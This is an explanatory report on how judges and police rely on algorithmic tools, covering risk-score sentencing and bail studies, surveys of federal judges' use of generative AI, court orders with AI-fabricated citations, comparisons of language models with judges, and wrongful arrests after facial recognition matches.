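Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s. For people convicted of nonviolent felonies, a low score led to a recommendation of diversion, a sentence other than jail or prison. For people convicted of sex offences, a high score raised the top of the recommended sentence range. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied how judges used the scores in both kinds of case.

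Like Albright, they compared people on either side of a cutoff. Nonviolent offenders who just qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders whose scores just crossed the threshold for longer sentences got sentences 34% longer than those just under it. A difference of a point or two could thus change a sentence by months or years. Yet judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion based on their scores.

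Stevenson and Doleac estimated the reform's overall effect by comparing eligible offenders with those it did not cover, before and after it began. Sentences rose for nonviolent offenders with high scores and fell for those with low scores, and these changes offset each other, leaving the total use of jail and prison the same. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a large change in either direction. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the score had helped judges identify riskier people. Judges also appeared to use the score less over time.

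Part of the reason is that judges were lenient with young defendants. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of future crime, so young defendants got high scores, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason to blame someone less. The scores still made sentencing harsher for the young, raising their chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increase was 15 points.

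A judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old may fully accept his high score, so this is another example of the omitted payoff problem. Such leniency also limits what any such tool can achieve, because the judge won't act on age, one of the formula's most informative inputs.

Stevenson and Doleac checked two other possible reasons for the disappointing result. The records did not support the first, that prison cancelled the benefit of locking up high-risk people by making them more likely to offend later, since those who went to prison reoffended less over the following seven years. The second was that the score predicted reoffending poorly. A version they built under ideal conditions explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. Both scores could still sort many people into higher- and lower-risk groups, but it is not clear that they gave judges much new information.

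The sex offence score unintentionally shortened the average sentence. The reform gave judges permission only to lengthen these sentences, but they became more lenient toward people with low scores. In interviews, many Virginia judges said they had more to fear from a bad release than from a needless detention. A low score may have given them a second opinion to point to if something went wrong. Albright gives the same explanation for Kentucky. It is a guess in both cases, but it has some support because it fits two different courts making different kinds of decisions.

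The reform's effects did not detectably differ by race across the state, although a moderate increase in sentences for Black defendants remains possible. But racial disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the score. Black defendants there had higher scores, and judges also treated them more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

### Measuring what overrides add

Stevenson and Doleac could see that judges departed from the score, but could not easily tell whether those departures were right. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied that question in a large mid-Atlantic city where bail judges saw both a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. The records run from October 2016 to March 2020, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

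A lenient judge will usually see more missed court dates than a strict one because the lenient judge releases more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge overrides the recommendations only to release more people, and otherwise ranks defendants as the algorithm does, the two will have the same misconduct rate. Any difference comes from disagreement over which defendants are riskier.

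Suppose a judge releases 70 of every 100 defendants, and 14 of those 70 (20%) miss court or commit a new offence. The algorithm would instead release the 70 people with the lowest scores. The judge jailed some of the people the algorithm would release, so the researchers, like Kleinberg and colleagues, use other judges' decisions to estimate how those people would have behaved.

Suppose that, among defendants with those same low scores, one set of judges releases 80% and sees a misconduct rate of 15%, while a more lenient set releases 90% and sees 16%. If the trend continues, a judge who released all of them would see 17%, which is the estimate for the algorithm. The first judge's overrides have therefore raised the misconduct rate by 3 percentage points.

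The last step, from 90% to 100%, is the least reliable because no judge released everyone. Angelova and colleagues got similar results from several ways of extending the trend, including one that gives only upper and lower limits for the people whom even the most lenient judge jailed.

In the 2023 version of Angelova and colleagues' study, judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides by flipping a coin. In the published version, 90% of judges still did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better.

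The more accurate judges had similar politics, demographics and years of experience to the less accurate ones, but far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The difference in accuracy seems to come from how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the less accurate judges gave much more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate judges gave more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

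The less accurate judges also jailed more low-risk people after an unrelated defendant was arrested for serious violence while awaiting trial, with no detectable improvement in misconduct. Angelova and colleagues interpret the increase as overreaction to a vivid event. Albright points out that fear of blame would also produce it, because such an arrest makes leniency look worse to the public.

### The case for more deference

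Angelova and colleagues' result suggests that most judges in that city would have done better by following the algorithm more. Kleinberg and colleagues reached the same conclusion on a larger scale, using a simulation to estimate that an algorithm could cut crime by about a quarter without jailing more people. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges in that study erred by releasing defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%. Strict judges also jailed additional defendants from all along the risk scale instead of concentrating on the riskiest.

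Judges seem to have given too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Someone like Cole, who faces a felony charge but has a short record, could spend weeks in jail because of this error. In the simulation, the algorithm achieved its gains while reducing racial disparities.

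A simulation in which software decides every case is a poor forecast of what happens when software only advises judges, and in Virginia the difference was large. Stevenson and Doleac expect judges' reluctance to jail young people to affect bail decisions too, even where the law tells judges to consider only risk. If so, some decisions that look like bad predictions in Kleinberg and colleagues' data were judges showing mercy, and the possible gains are smaller than the simulation implies.

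Rambachan's reanalysis of the same data supports deferring to an algorithm in a narrower set of cases. Replacing judges' decisions only where they made systematic mistakes was better than leaving every decision to them. Whether replacing all of their decisions was better or worse depended on how one valued jailing fewer people against preventing misconduct.

### Elections and ignored scores

If fear of blame makes judges follow advice, they should follow it more when voters are paying attention. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* tested this with bail judges in competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct changed little.

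Faith in machines and anchoring cannot easily explain the pattern, because the formula did not become more persuasive for a few weeks and then less so. Fear of voters can explain it, but a judge who simply became harsher before an election would also follow more advice to detain. Decisions about low-risk defendants can separate these two explanations, because a judge who had only become harsher would also jail more of them, against the recommendation.

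Defendants who were jailed because of the month in which their cases were heard gained nothing from having a judge check the score. Some of them would presumably have returned to court, so a judge who followed the advice to detain them, but would have released them in another month, made an over-reliance error. More public attention led judges to agree with the algorithm more often without noticeably improving their decisions.

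Elsewhere judges pay the tools little attention. Garrett and Monahan complained in *Judging Risk* that critics had argued about accuracy and bias but neglected how judges use risk assessment in practice. Pruss interviewed judges about an instrument for predicting reoffending and found that they ignored it. Albright cites this work and an ethnography by Christin as evidence that people use algorithms differently from how institutions expect.

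Interviews can uncover reasons that court records leave out, such as a judge finding a score useless or receiving it too late. They are less reliable for determining whether a score influenced a decision, as the mismatched explanations in Kennedy and colleagues' experiments suggest. Virginia's judges refused most of the diversions the score recommended, but people on either side of the cutoff still got very different sentences.

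### What the pooled studies add

Combining results from many courts might average out the peculiarities of Kentucky or Virginia. In 2019, Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies of risk instruments. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in these studies the instruments were associated with less incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63) and less reoffending (0.85).

An odds ratio compares odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If a court would lock up 50 of 100 people without an instrument, the odds are 1. An odds ratio of 0.63 would lower the odds to 0.63, or about 39 people locked up. If 30 of 100 people would otherwise have reoffended, an odds ratio of 0.85 would lower that to about 27.

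Eleven fewer people behind bars out of every 50 would be a large change for most courts, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small. A better reason for caution is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. Courts often adopt risk instruments as part of a wider effort to jail fewer people, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the instrument's effect from that of everything else the court did. Stevenson and Doleac, who had a comparison group in Virginia, found no drop in incarceration among nonviolent offenders.

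In 2024, Lawson and colleagues reviewed 21 articles to see whether the instruments widened racial gaps. They found little evidence that the instruments did, and they too said that good studies were scarce. A pooled average could easily hide a result like Kentucky's, where the recommendation helped both groups but helped white defendants almost twice as much.

### Whether a modest effect rules out over-reliance

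Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in their review that the "available empirical evidence does not suggest over-reliance". They point out that risk instruments have small effects on decisions (in Dane County, errors did not detectably change), that judges often override the advice, and that the influence of Virginia's score declined. They do not cite Albright's Kentucky study.

Judges did not simply approve whatever the computer recommended, which was the simplest fear about risk scores. In Kentucky they rejected about half of the lenient recommendations, and in Virginia they rejected more than half of the recommended diversions. Virginia's score also lost some influence over time, whereas research on automation suggests it should have gained influence as judges became complacent with practice.

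A small average effect is much weaker evidence, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out, as they did in Dane County, and hide errors caused by over-reliance. In Virginia, total incarceration stayed flat while sentences near the cutoff differed by almost a quarter.

The effect was substantial in Kentucky, where the law changed the decision for about 15 of every 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants. The estimates cover the judges' decisions but not what the defendants did next, so they don't show how many of those changes were mistakes. Suppose 12 of the 15 defendants would have come back to court without trouble and 3 would not. Judged by outcomes, the recommendation would have corrected 12 errors and caused 3 new ones, and those 3 would count as over-reliance. With a different split, the law might have done more harm than good. The Kentucky estimates refute the idea that judges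 barely respond to advice, but they don't show whether judges respond too much.

Frequent overrides do not rule out automation bias either, since the same judge can reject good advice in some cases and accept bad advice in others. Angelova and colleagues' study is good evidence that most judges reject advice badly, but it was not designed to count how often they accept advice they should have rejected. A judge who followed every recommendation would have exactly the algorithm's misconduct rate, so she would appear to do no harm even if she could have seen that many of the recommendations were wrong.

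A direct test of over-reliance needs advice that is wrong for a reason unrelated to the defendant, such as the calculation errors that shifted sentences in Bushway, Owens and Piehl's study of sentencing guidelines. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list that study as evidence of anchoring among human judges but do not use it in their conclusion about over-reliance. The study concerns guidelines rather than risk scores, although in Virginia the risk score was part of the guidelines.

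Researchers could run the same test on bail by comparing defendants whose records wrongly list a closed case as pending with otherwise identical defendants whose records are correct. The comparison would show how many people judges held on money bail because of a clerical mistake. It would also help to know whether the judge had access to the correct record, because a judge who could not have found the error may have relied on the score reasonably.

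## Generative AI in judges' chambers

When a judge follows a bad risk score, the mistake may never be discovered. Some mistakes in AI-drafted rulings are easier to prove, because anyone with a legal database can check whether a cited case exists. Two American federal judges issued rulings with AI errors in the summer of 2025, and both blamed a staff member for using the tool.

### How many judges use AI

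For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) sent a survey to 502 judges chosen at random from the 1,738 active judges in most American federal courts below the Supreme Court. In December 2025, 112 of them answered. Of these, 62% said they had used at least one of twelve named AI tools in their work, but only 22% used one weekly or daily. The most widely used tool was the AI research feature in Westlaw, a legal database, which 38% had used. ChatGPT came second at 29%, and no judge used it daily for work.

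The share of judges who report using AI depends on how the question is asked. When a later question listed tasks, 51% chose "I don't use AI in my work", including 15 judges who had just reported using one of the tools, three of them weekly. Some judges may not think of a feature inside Westlaw as AI.

Legal research was the most common task (30%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). Of the 110 judges who answered this question, only two said they used AI to draft orders or other documents filed in cases, and two said they used it to make decisions. Drafting and deciding carry the greatest risk of over-reliance, so these numbers are reassuring if judges answered candidly. But using AI for research is also risky. One judge's clerk wrote a legal memo and then, out of curiosity, used an AI tool to generate another version, in which ten of the eleven cases cited were fake.

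Judges reported somewhat more AI use by their staff, with 40% saying that others in their chambers used it for legal research. They may not know the full extent of this use, and one judge wrote, "I am not certain whether they use any type of AI." The survey is therefore least reliable on AI use by clerks and interns, which both federal judges said was the source of their errors.

The survey's 22.3% response rate leaves considerable doubt about its results. Jaitley and colleagues put the margin of error at about 9 percentage points either way, but this covers only random sampling error and assumes that the 390 judges who did not answer resemble the 112 who did. If those who did not answer were half as likely to use AI every week, the true share of weekly users would be about 14% instead of 22%. They might equally be heavier users who preferred not to say so. Bankruptcy judges responded at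 a much higher rate than appeals judges, of whom only six replied, but weighting each group by its actual size still gives about 22%.

For comparison, 55% of the judges in Pakistan's JudgeGPT trial who had no access to the chatbot used AI weekly, but they had volunteered to try an AI tool and were probably keener on AI than most of their colleagues.

### What judges allow

Jaitley and colleagues also asked judges what they let the people in their chambers do.

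| Policy on AI use in chambers | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Permitted and encouraged | 7.4% |
| Permitted | 25.9% |
| Discouraged but not formally prohibited | 17.6% |
| Formally prohibited | 20.4% |
| No official policy | 24.1% |
| Nobody else works in chambers | 4.6% |

Judges who encourage or prohibit AI may still make exceptions. One judge who encourages AI forbids staff to use it to write any part of an order, and another who formally prohibits AI lets clerks use Westlaw's AI for research. About 61% of judges said that the court administration had offered no AI training or that they weren't sure whether it had, and only 29% had attended AI training.

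Many judges who allow AI told their staff to verify everything it produces, but people may not keep doing so. One judge worried about editing an employee's work and missing a nuance that he or she would have caught when working alone, and thought AI multiplied this risk. The worry applies to any delegated draft, which is one reason automation bias is hard to identify in a judge's office.

Checking also takes up some of the time AI saves. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) describes an experiment by Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who co-wrote the survey. After he wrote a 130-page ruling in the usual way and released it, he had an AI tool draft the findings of fact from public court documents. He estimates that such a tool could cut the wait for a ruling from ten months to two, including the time to validate the draft.

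Rodriguez was unusually well placed to judge the AI's draft because he had already worked through the evidence and written his own. A judge who starts with the AI's draft has to go back to the file to find its errors. Skipping that step saves even more time, and the ruling may look as good as one that was checked.

### Judge Wingate's restraining order

Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, was hearing a challenge to a 2025 state law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. On 20 July 2025 he entered a temporary restraining order, which blocks a law for a short time while the court considers the case. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, later found a series of falsehoods in it, which Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, describes:

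- The order named as plaintiffs 11 people and organisations that had never been parties to the case.
- It attributed four phrases to the law, including "critical race theory", that appear nowhere in its text.
- It cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the court's record.
- It claimed, without evidence, that the law had already led three colleges or universities to cancel programmes.

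The state's lawyers pointed out errors two days later. The court removed the order from its public docket and replaced it with a corrected version backdated to 20 July. It called the mistakes "clerical" and refused to put the original back. The appeals court could read the original only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion.

The corrected order still cited a case that does not exist, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk* (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). Mississippi Today, a news outlet, had publicly questioned the citation in July 2025.

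Wingate explained the errors that October, after Senator Chuck Grassley asked what part AI had played. He wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, a generative AI tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant". The court had then docketed an early draft by mistake, before it went through his chambers' usual review. He called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight" and said he had introduced a new review plan for draft opinions.

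On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit threw out the preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order that Wingate had since issued to block the law, and gave the case to another judge. Its reasons included both the fabrications and his misreading of Supreme Court precedent. Judge Jerry Smith's opinion blamed the district court "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent" for ignoring and manipulating the governing law. A second judge joined the opinion, and the third agreed only with the result.

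The panel imposed no sanction on Wingate. Lawyers, by contrast, can face discipline. The Fifth Circuit said in an opinion in another case that existing rules, such as one that lets it discipline lawyers, were enough to deter their misuse of generative AI.

Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that an appeals judge asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed Wingate's decision. The answer also determines whether this was over-reliance in the strict sense. Wingate may have decided to block the law before the clerk opened Perplexity, in which case the tool supplied bad reasons for a decision he had already made. The Fifth Circuit did not rule on whether the law is constitutional, so it remains open whether blocking it was wrong.

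### An intern's draft and a lawyer's draft

Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew a June 2025 opinion because it contained errors. According to Bloomberg Government, he told Grassley that an intern had used generative AI, and he banned his staff from using it for research and drafting. He also said the intern's law school strictly prohibited AI in internships. If so, the intern was already banned from using AI and the errors happened anyway, which is a reason to doubt that a second ban will help much unless someone also checks the drafts.

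Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California who uses AI for first drafts of some orders, told Bloomberg Government that judges often don't realise how new interns learned to write. Many used AI at law school and may assume it is acceptable in chambers too.

In a divorce dispute, *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals considered a trial judge's order that relied on two cases that do not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, and the judge had signed it. American judges often ask one side to write a proposed order, which saves time but gives the drafting to someone with an interest in the result. The appeals court suspected that the lawyer had used AI. It threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500.

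The Georgia judge may not have known that AI was involved, and a ban on AI in chambers would not have prevented the error. Such errors are hard for a busy court to catch. One judge in Jaitley and colleagues' survey, who has 3,500 to 5,500 cases at a time, did not expect to spot invented cases in lawyers' filings unless the opposing lawyers pointed them out. That safeguard is weak when the other side has no lawyer or its lawyer doesn't look up the citations.

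### Automation bias, carelessness or a missing review

A false citation proves that nobody checked it properly, but there are several possible reasons. A clerk with automation bias would trust an AI tool's draft too much, while a careless clerk would check any draft badly, including a colleague's. In an office with a faulty procedure, a draft could reach the docket without going to anyone whose job was to check it.

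Wingate's account of the first order describes a procedural failure. If he never reviewed the draft, he cannot have trusted it too much. It is harder to tell whether the clerk did. The clerk could have opened the complaint to check who the plaintiffs were, so leaving 11 false plaintiffs in the draft looks like a commission error. But if this really was an early draft, the clerk may have intended to check it later.

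A skipped review explains the corrected order less easily, because somebody revised it after the state had pointed out fabrications and still left in the nonexistent case. Trust in the AI tool is an unlikely reason, since the tool was by then obviously unreliable. Whoever made the corrections may have dealt only with the errors the state had raised, which would be equally careless if a person had invented the case.

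In Georgia, the judge relied on a lawyer, who has a professional duty not to mislead the court. If the lawyer copied the cases from a chatbot without looking them up, the lawyer may have shown automation bias, while the judge made the older mistake of trusting one side's draft. The public account of Neals's opinion attributes the problem to the intern's use of AI but gives too little detail to classify the mistake. Someone else would normally need to check an intern's work, and the classification depends on whether anyone did and how.

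Court offices have records that could help show how carefully staff review AI drafts. A draft's edit history might show whether anyone changed the AI's output before the order was final. Database logs could show whether a clerk opened the cited cases, and docketing records would show who approved the order. A court could also compare its AI-assisted drafts with those that clerks wrote alone. If staff looked up every citation in a colleague's draft but only half of those in an AI tool's draft, general carelessness would not explain the difference.

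A cleaner experiment would vary only the supposed source, as Kennedy and colleagues' did. Researchers could plant false citations in a draft and tell half of the clerks that AI had written it and the other half that a fellow clerk had. After so much bad publicity about AI, clerks might check the supposed AI draft more carefully. AI could still cause errors by producing polished text, because readers might check a polished draft less carefully whoever supposedly wrote it. To test this, the researchers would have to vary the draft's polish as well as its supposed author.

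### Why these cases give no error rate

Nobody knows how many rulings judges or their staff have prepared with AI, or how many of those contain unnoticed errors, so the error rate can't be calculated from the known cases alone. Suppose that federal chambers issue 10,000 AI-assisted orders in a year and outsiders find serious errors in two. If outsiders catch every serious error, the rate is one in 5,000. If they catch only one in 50, then 100 orders contained them and the rate is one in 100.

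The errors that outsiders find are also unrepresentative. Mississippi's lawyers knew who was challenging the law, so they could immediately notice 11 extra plaintiffs. A summary that leaves out one side's best argument contains no false name to look up, and the losing party might mistake this omission error for ordinary disagreement by the judge. One judge in the survey had heard of an AI transcript summary that included a witness who never testified. That invention was conspicuous, but a summary that left out a real witness could easily go unnoticed.

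Even a reliable count of errors in AI-assisted rulings would not show whether AI had made rulings less accurate, because clerks misquoted cases and misread records long before they had chatbots. Reports of the AI scandals don't include a figure for those errors. To measure AI's effect on accuracy, a court would have to check random samples of its rulings prepared with and without AI.

The publicity affects how other judges behave. One judge told Jaitley and colleagues that other judges' mistakes had stopped them from exploring AI further. Another said they would seriously consider resigning if they published an opinion with invented citations. Albright thinks official advice protected judges in Kentucky from blame. A chatbot gives judges no such protection, so fear of blame can lead them to rely on it too little.

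### When a model follows the law more closely than judges

Under-reliance would be harmful if language models applied the law better than judges do. Posner and Saran tested this in *Silicon Formalism* (2026) by giving OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that 61 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Klerman and Spamann. A woman had been badly injured in a car driven by her friend, and her pain and suffering were worth $750,000. The judge had to decide whether to apply Kansas law, which caps such damages at $250,000, or Nebraska law, which has no cap.

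The answer depended on where the court sat. In the Wyoming version, courts follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In the South Dakota version, they follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers designed the case so that this was the state where both people lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which person was more sympathetic. The judges had 50 minutes and the full text of every legal source the two sides cited.

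The judges chose the legally correct state 52% of the time, barely better than chance. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose it every time. A few older models did slightly worse than the judges. Sympathy for one of the parties swayed neither the judges nor GPT-5.

Under Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's test, judges should defer to the model in this case, because everything relevant was in the file and they had no private knowledge (U) with which to improve on GPT-5's answer. By the experiment's standard, any judge who saw that answer and overrode it would have been wrong. But no judge saw it, so the experiment compares judges with a model and does not show how judges would use its advice.

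*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compared GPT-4o, an older model, with 31 federal judges on a war crimes appeal. Depending on the version of the case, the defendant was either remorseful and had worked for reconciliation, or was unrepentant and mocked the tribunal. An earlier ruling supported either upholding his conviction or reversing it. When the ruling supported upholding the conviction but the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs, while the judges did so 40% of the time. Law students given the same case behaved much more like GPT-4o than like the judges.

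The judges never mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, although it had apparently influenced them. An appeals court that reads only the reasons would miss that influence. Likewise, a reader cannot tell from the text of Wingate's orders whether the invented citations swayed him.

The war crimes result is less solid than the car accident result. The 31 judges were split across four versions of the case. The law did not oblige them to follow the earlier ruling, and a defendant's remorse could arguably bear on what he intended. GPT-4o could not process the longest documents, so it worked from its own summaries of them. Its 100 runs also show how consistent one model is, which is not equivalent to the decisions of 100 judges.

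Posner and Saran are unsure that following the law more closely makes a better judge. South Dakota's standard gives judges some discretion, and some of the 48% who departed from the expected answer may have been using it. Wyoming's rule gives no such discretion, so the same defence does not apply to that version. Some legal scholars also think judges should sometimes bend a rule to avoid an unjust result, and that the law develops partly because they do. A judge with that view who deferred to GPT-5 would be giving up a decision about justice as well as one about law.

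Both experiments also supplied the facts and the genuine legal sources. Wingate's clerk used AI on a draft that ended up with false plaintiffs, false quotations from the law and a nonexistent case. GPT-5's perfect score is good evidence that a model can apply a rule to a complete and accurate file, but it gives a judge no reason to accept a citation or a list of plaintiffs without checking it against the case or the complaint.

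## How police officers act on AI output

A detective can test a face match against evidence that the software did not produce, such as work records or a fingerprint. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), an investigation of American police records, found that in every then-known case of wrongful arrest after a face match, police had not independently connected the person to the crime.

### Where a face search can go wrong

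A poor probe image makes the search results, and any police work that relies on them, less reliable. The software may still return its closest candidates when the face is barely visible or when the culprit's photograph isn't in the gallery.

Many systems also attach a score to each candidate. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested Robert Dillon in 2024 after a search returned what Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* calls a "93 percent match". A similarity score measures how alike two pictures are. It doesn't mean there was a 93% chance that Dillon was the man in the picture, because that chance also depends on how many other people look just as similar. Suppose a gallery holds 250,000 people and one stranger in 50,000 would score as high as the culprit. About five innocent people would then have that score. Even if the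 culprit is in the gallery too, a detective who picks one of the six at random will be wrong five times out of six.

A human reviewer is supposed to remove the lookalikes from facial recognition results. In Detroit's case against Robert Williams, a trained examiner for the state of Michigan chose him from hundreds of candidates. The examiner later described under oath how well Williams's lips, cheeks and facial hair matched those of a watch thief, but Williams was not the thief. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) cites tests in which facial examiners had average error rates of around 30%, even with clearer pictures than police usually have. A detective who agrees with the examiner that the two faces look alike adds little evidence, because the software chose the candidate for that likeness.

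A witness line-up built around the software's candidate has the same weakness. Suppose police show witnesses photographs of 100 suspects, each in a line-up with five other people. Half of the suspects are guilty, and witnesses pick out 40 of those 50. If the innocent suspects look no more like the culprit than the other five people do, witnesses who guess will pick about one in six of them, or 8. Of the 48 suspects picked, 40 (83%) are then guilty. But if software selected the innocent suspects because they look like the culprit, witnesses might pick 30 of them. Only 40 of the 70 suspects picked (57%) would then be guilty, barely more than the 50% among all the suspects.

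In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, Yu and Wessler trace at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind. Both work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has sued several police departments over false matches.

A judge who signs a warrant is often the last check before an arrest, but sees only what the police submit. In Dillon's case, the police submitted the match and a restaurant employee's choice from a line-up. According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), they left out that an employee had called the suspect a "regular", although Dillon lived five hours away. They also left out a search of licence plate readers that found no trace of his car near the restaurant. The ACLU represents Dillon, and these are claims in his lawsuit.

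### Christopher Gatlin's arrest

In December 2020, two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform near St. Louis. The Washington Post reconstructed the investigation from court records and police video. Detective Matthew Shute studied video footage, asked around at homeless shelters and repeatedly called Feldman, who had a brain injury from the attack and remembered almost nothing. Months later, Shute tried a facial recognition search. The image he submitted came from a blurry video and showed a man in a hood and a surgical mask, although the system's manual specified high-quality pictures.

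The software returned several candidates, and Shute built a case against one of them, Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four with no apparent connection to the scene. Gatlin's photograph was in the database because police had arrested him before, for traffic violations and on a burglary charge that prosecutors later dropped. City policy warned officers not to base any decision solely on a match.

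In August 2021, officers showed Feldman six photographs. He put Gatlin's on the discard pile and pointed to another man, saying, "I want to say it's him." The detectives did not immediately accept this, and Feldman brought Gatlin's photograph back, unsure which of the two men it was. Detective Matthew Welle asked him to think about the attacker's complexion, hair and clothing. When Feldman mentioned a hat, Welle encouraged him to cover part of each photograph with his hands and imagine both men in a stocking cap. Feldman then picked Gatlin. Welle said "Okay!" and told him to circle the picture and sign it.

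Police had no other evidence when they filed a complaint six days later, in which they wrote only that Gatlin "has been identified". He couldn't pay the $75,000 bond and spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor during a conditional release. In February 2024, a judge watched the video of the line-up and immediately excluded the identification. When asked in court whether he considered his steps a reliable way to identify a suspect, Shute answered, "I do not." Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month.

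This was over-reliance in the strict sense, since the police would have had no reason to arrest Gatlin without the false match. It also looks like a commission error, because the detectives kept to the software's candidate after the victim had pointed to someone else. Faith in the software may not be the only reason they did so. Shute had worked for months without a suspect, and the judge thought the detective had been "over zealous" to solve the crime. A detective that eager might have steered the witness just as hard if Gatlin's name had come from an anonymous tip.

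### Matches from another agency

In some cases the officers who made the decision had not run the face search and knew little about it. Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother, spent six months in jail for bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. According to Yu and Wessler, a bank investigator sent a picture of the fraudster to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The bank investigator told police in one county that face recognition had identified her, but not who had done the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that she had been "recognized" as a suspect in the first county's investigation, so they may not have known there was a software match to question.

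Angela Lipps, of Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail over bank frauds in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Sottile, in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*, reports that police in neighbouring West Fargo had searched with Clearview AI, a service with billions of photographs scraped from the internet. The image they searched with came from a fake identity card. West Fargo police did not think they had enough evidence to charge anyone, but they passed the result on. Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo police had also submitted the surveillance photographs. According to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026), the detectives thought those photographs had gone to the state's own system.

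Lipps's lawyer in Fargo found bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. The police chief said investigators had also taken steps independent of AI, but her lawyers said they had seen no sign that anyone checked whether she had travelled to North Dakota. The match may not explain all of her time in jail. Fargo police said they could not tell whether an extradition dispute or a probation violation had kept her in Tennessee. Her lawyers said they had seen an email notifying North Dakota officers of her arrest on the day it happened. In September 2026, TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reported that she was suing Fargo and the detective for $10 million.

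Fargo now requires a commander to review face searches and allows only state or federal bodies to run them. Detectives should at least know where a match came from.

### Known cases and the unknown error rate

In June 2026 the ACLU counted 15 people known to have suffered such arrests in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives "at least nine" as of March 2026. The ACLU's total appears to be at least one too low, because its list of states omits Kentucky, where police in Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after a face match. ID Tech reports that prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed he had not been at the bank.

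Most people known to have been wrongfully arrested after a false facial recognition match are Black. Federal tests in 2019 found that some facial recognition software was up to 100 times as likely to misidentify an Asian or Black person as it was to misidentify a white man. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes that the top-ranked algorithms now show very small differences between groups, though a police department may not be using one of them.

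The true number of wrongful arrests is almost certainly higher than any of these counts. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) drew on records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations in 15 states and found that many of the people arrested never learned that police had used facial recognition. In early 2025, only seven states had laws that explicitly required police or prosecutors to disclose its use. Kimberlee Williams was arrested in 2021, but the ACLU added her to its list only in 2026, and innocent people who plead guilty to get out of jail may never appear on it.

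As with AI-drafted rulings, a longer list of known mistakes would not give an error rate. Dividing 15 wrongful arrests by 1,000 investigations gives 1.5%, but this is not a meaningful error rate, because most departments supplied no records and most of the 15 arrests may come from those departments. Clearview alone has told potential investors that 3,100 American police departments use its tools.

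The Washington Post's best-known figure is a share of police departments, not of arrests. The newspaper identified 75 departments that used face recognition. Forty shared records of arrests, and 23 of those gave enough detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the 23, or about two-thirds, had arrested people on a match without independent evidence, usually against their own rules. Some of the people arrested may well have been guilty. In Florence, one of four people arrested in this way pleaded guilty, and the other three cases were still open.

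The reports are better evidence of automation bias than the totals. One officer called an uncorroborated result a "100% match", and another department wrote that software had "immediately and unquestionably" identified a thief. Osorio alleges in his lawsuit that Florence's policy already treated matches as leads only. If his account is right, a written warning was evidently not enough to protect him. The judge has let the suit proceed but has not decided whether Osorio's account is right.

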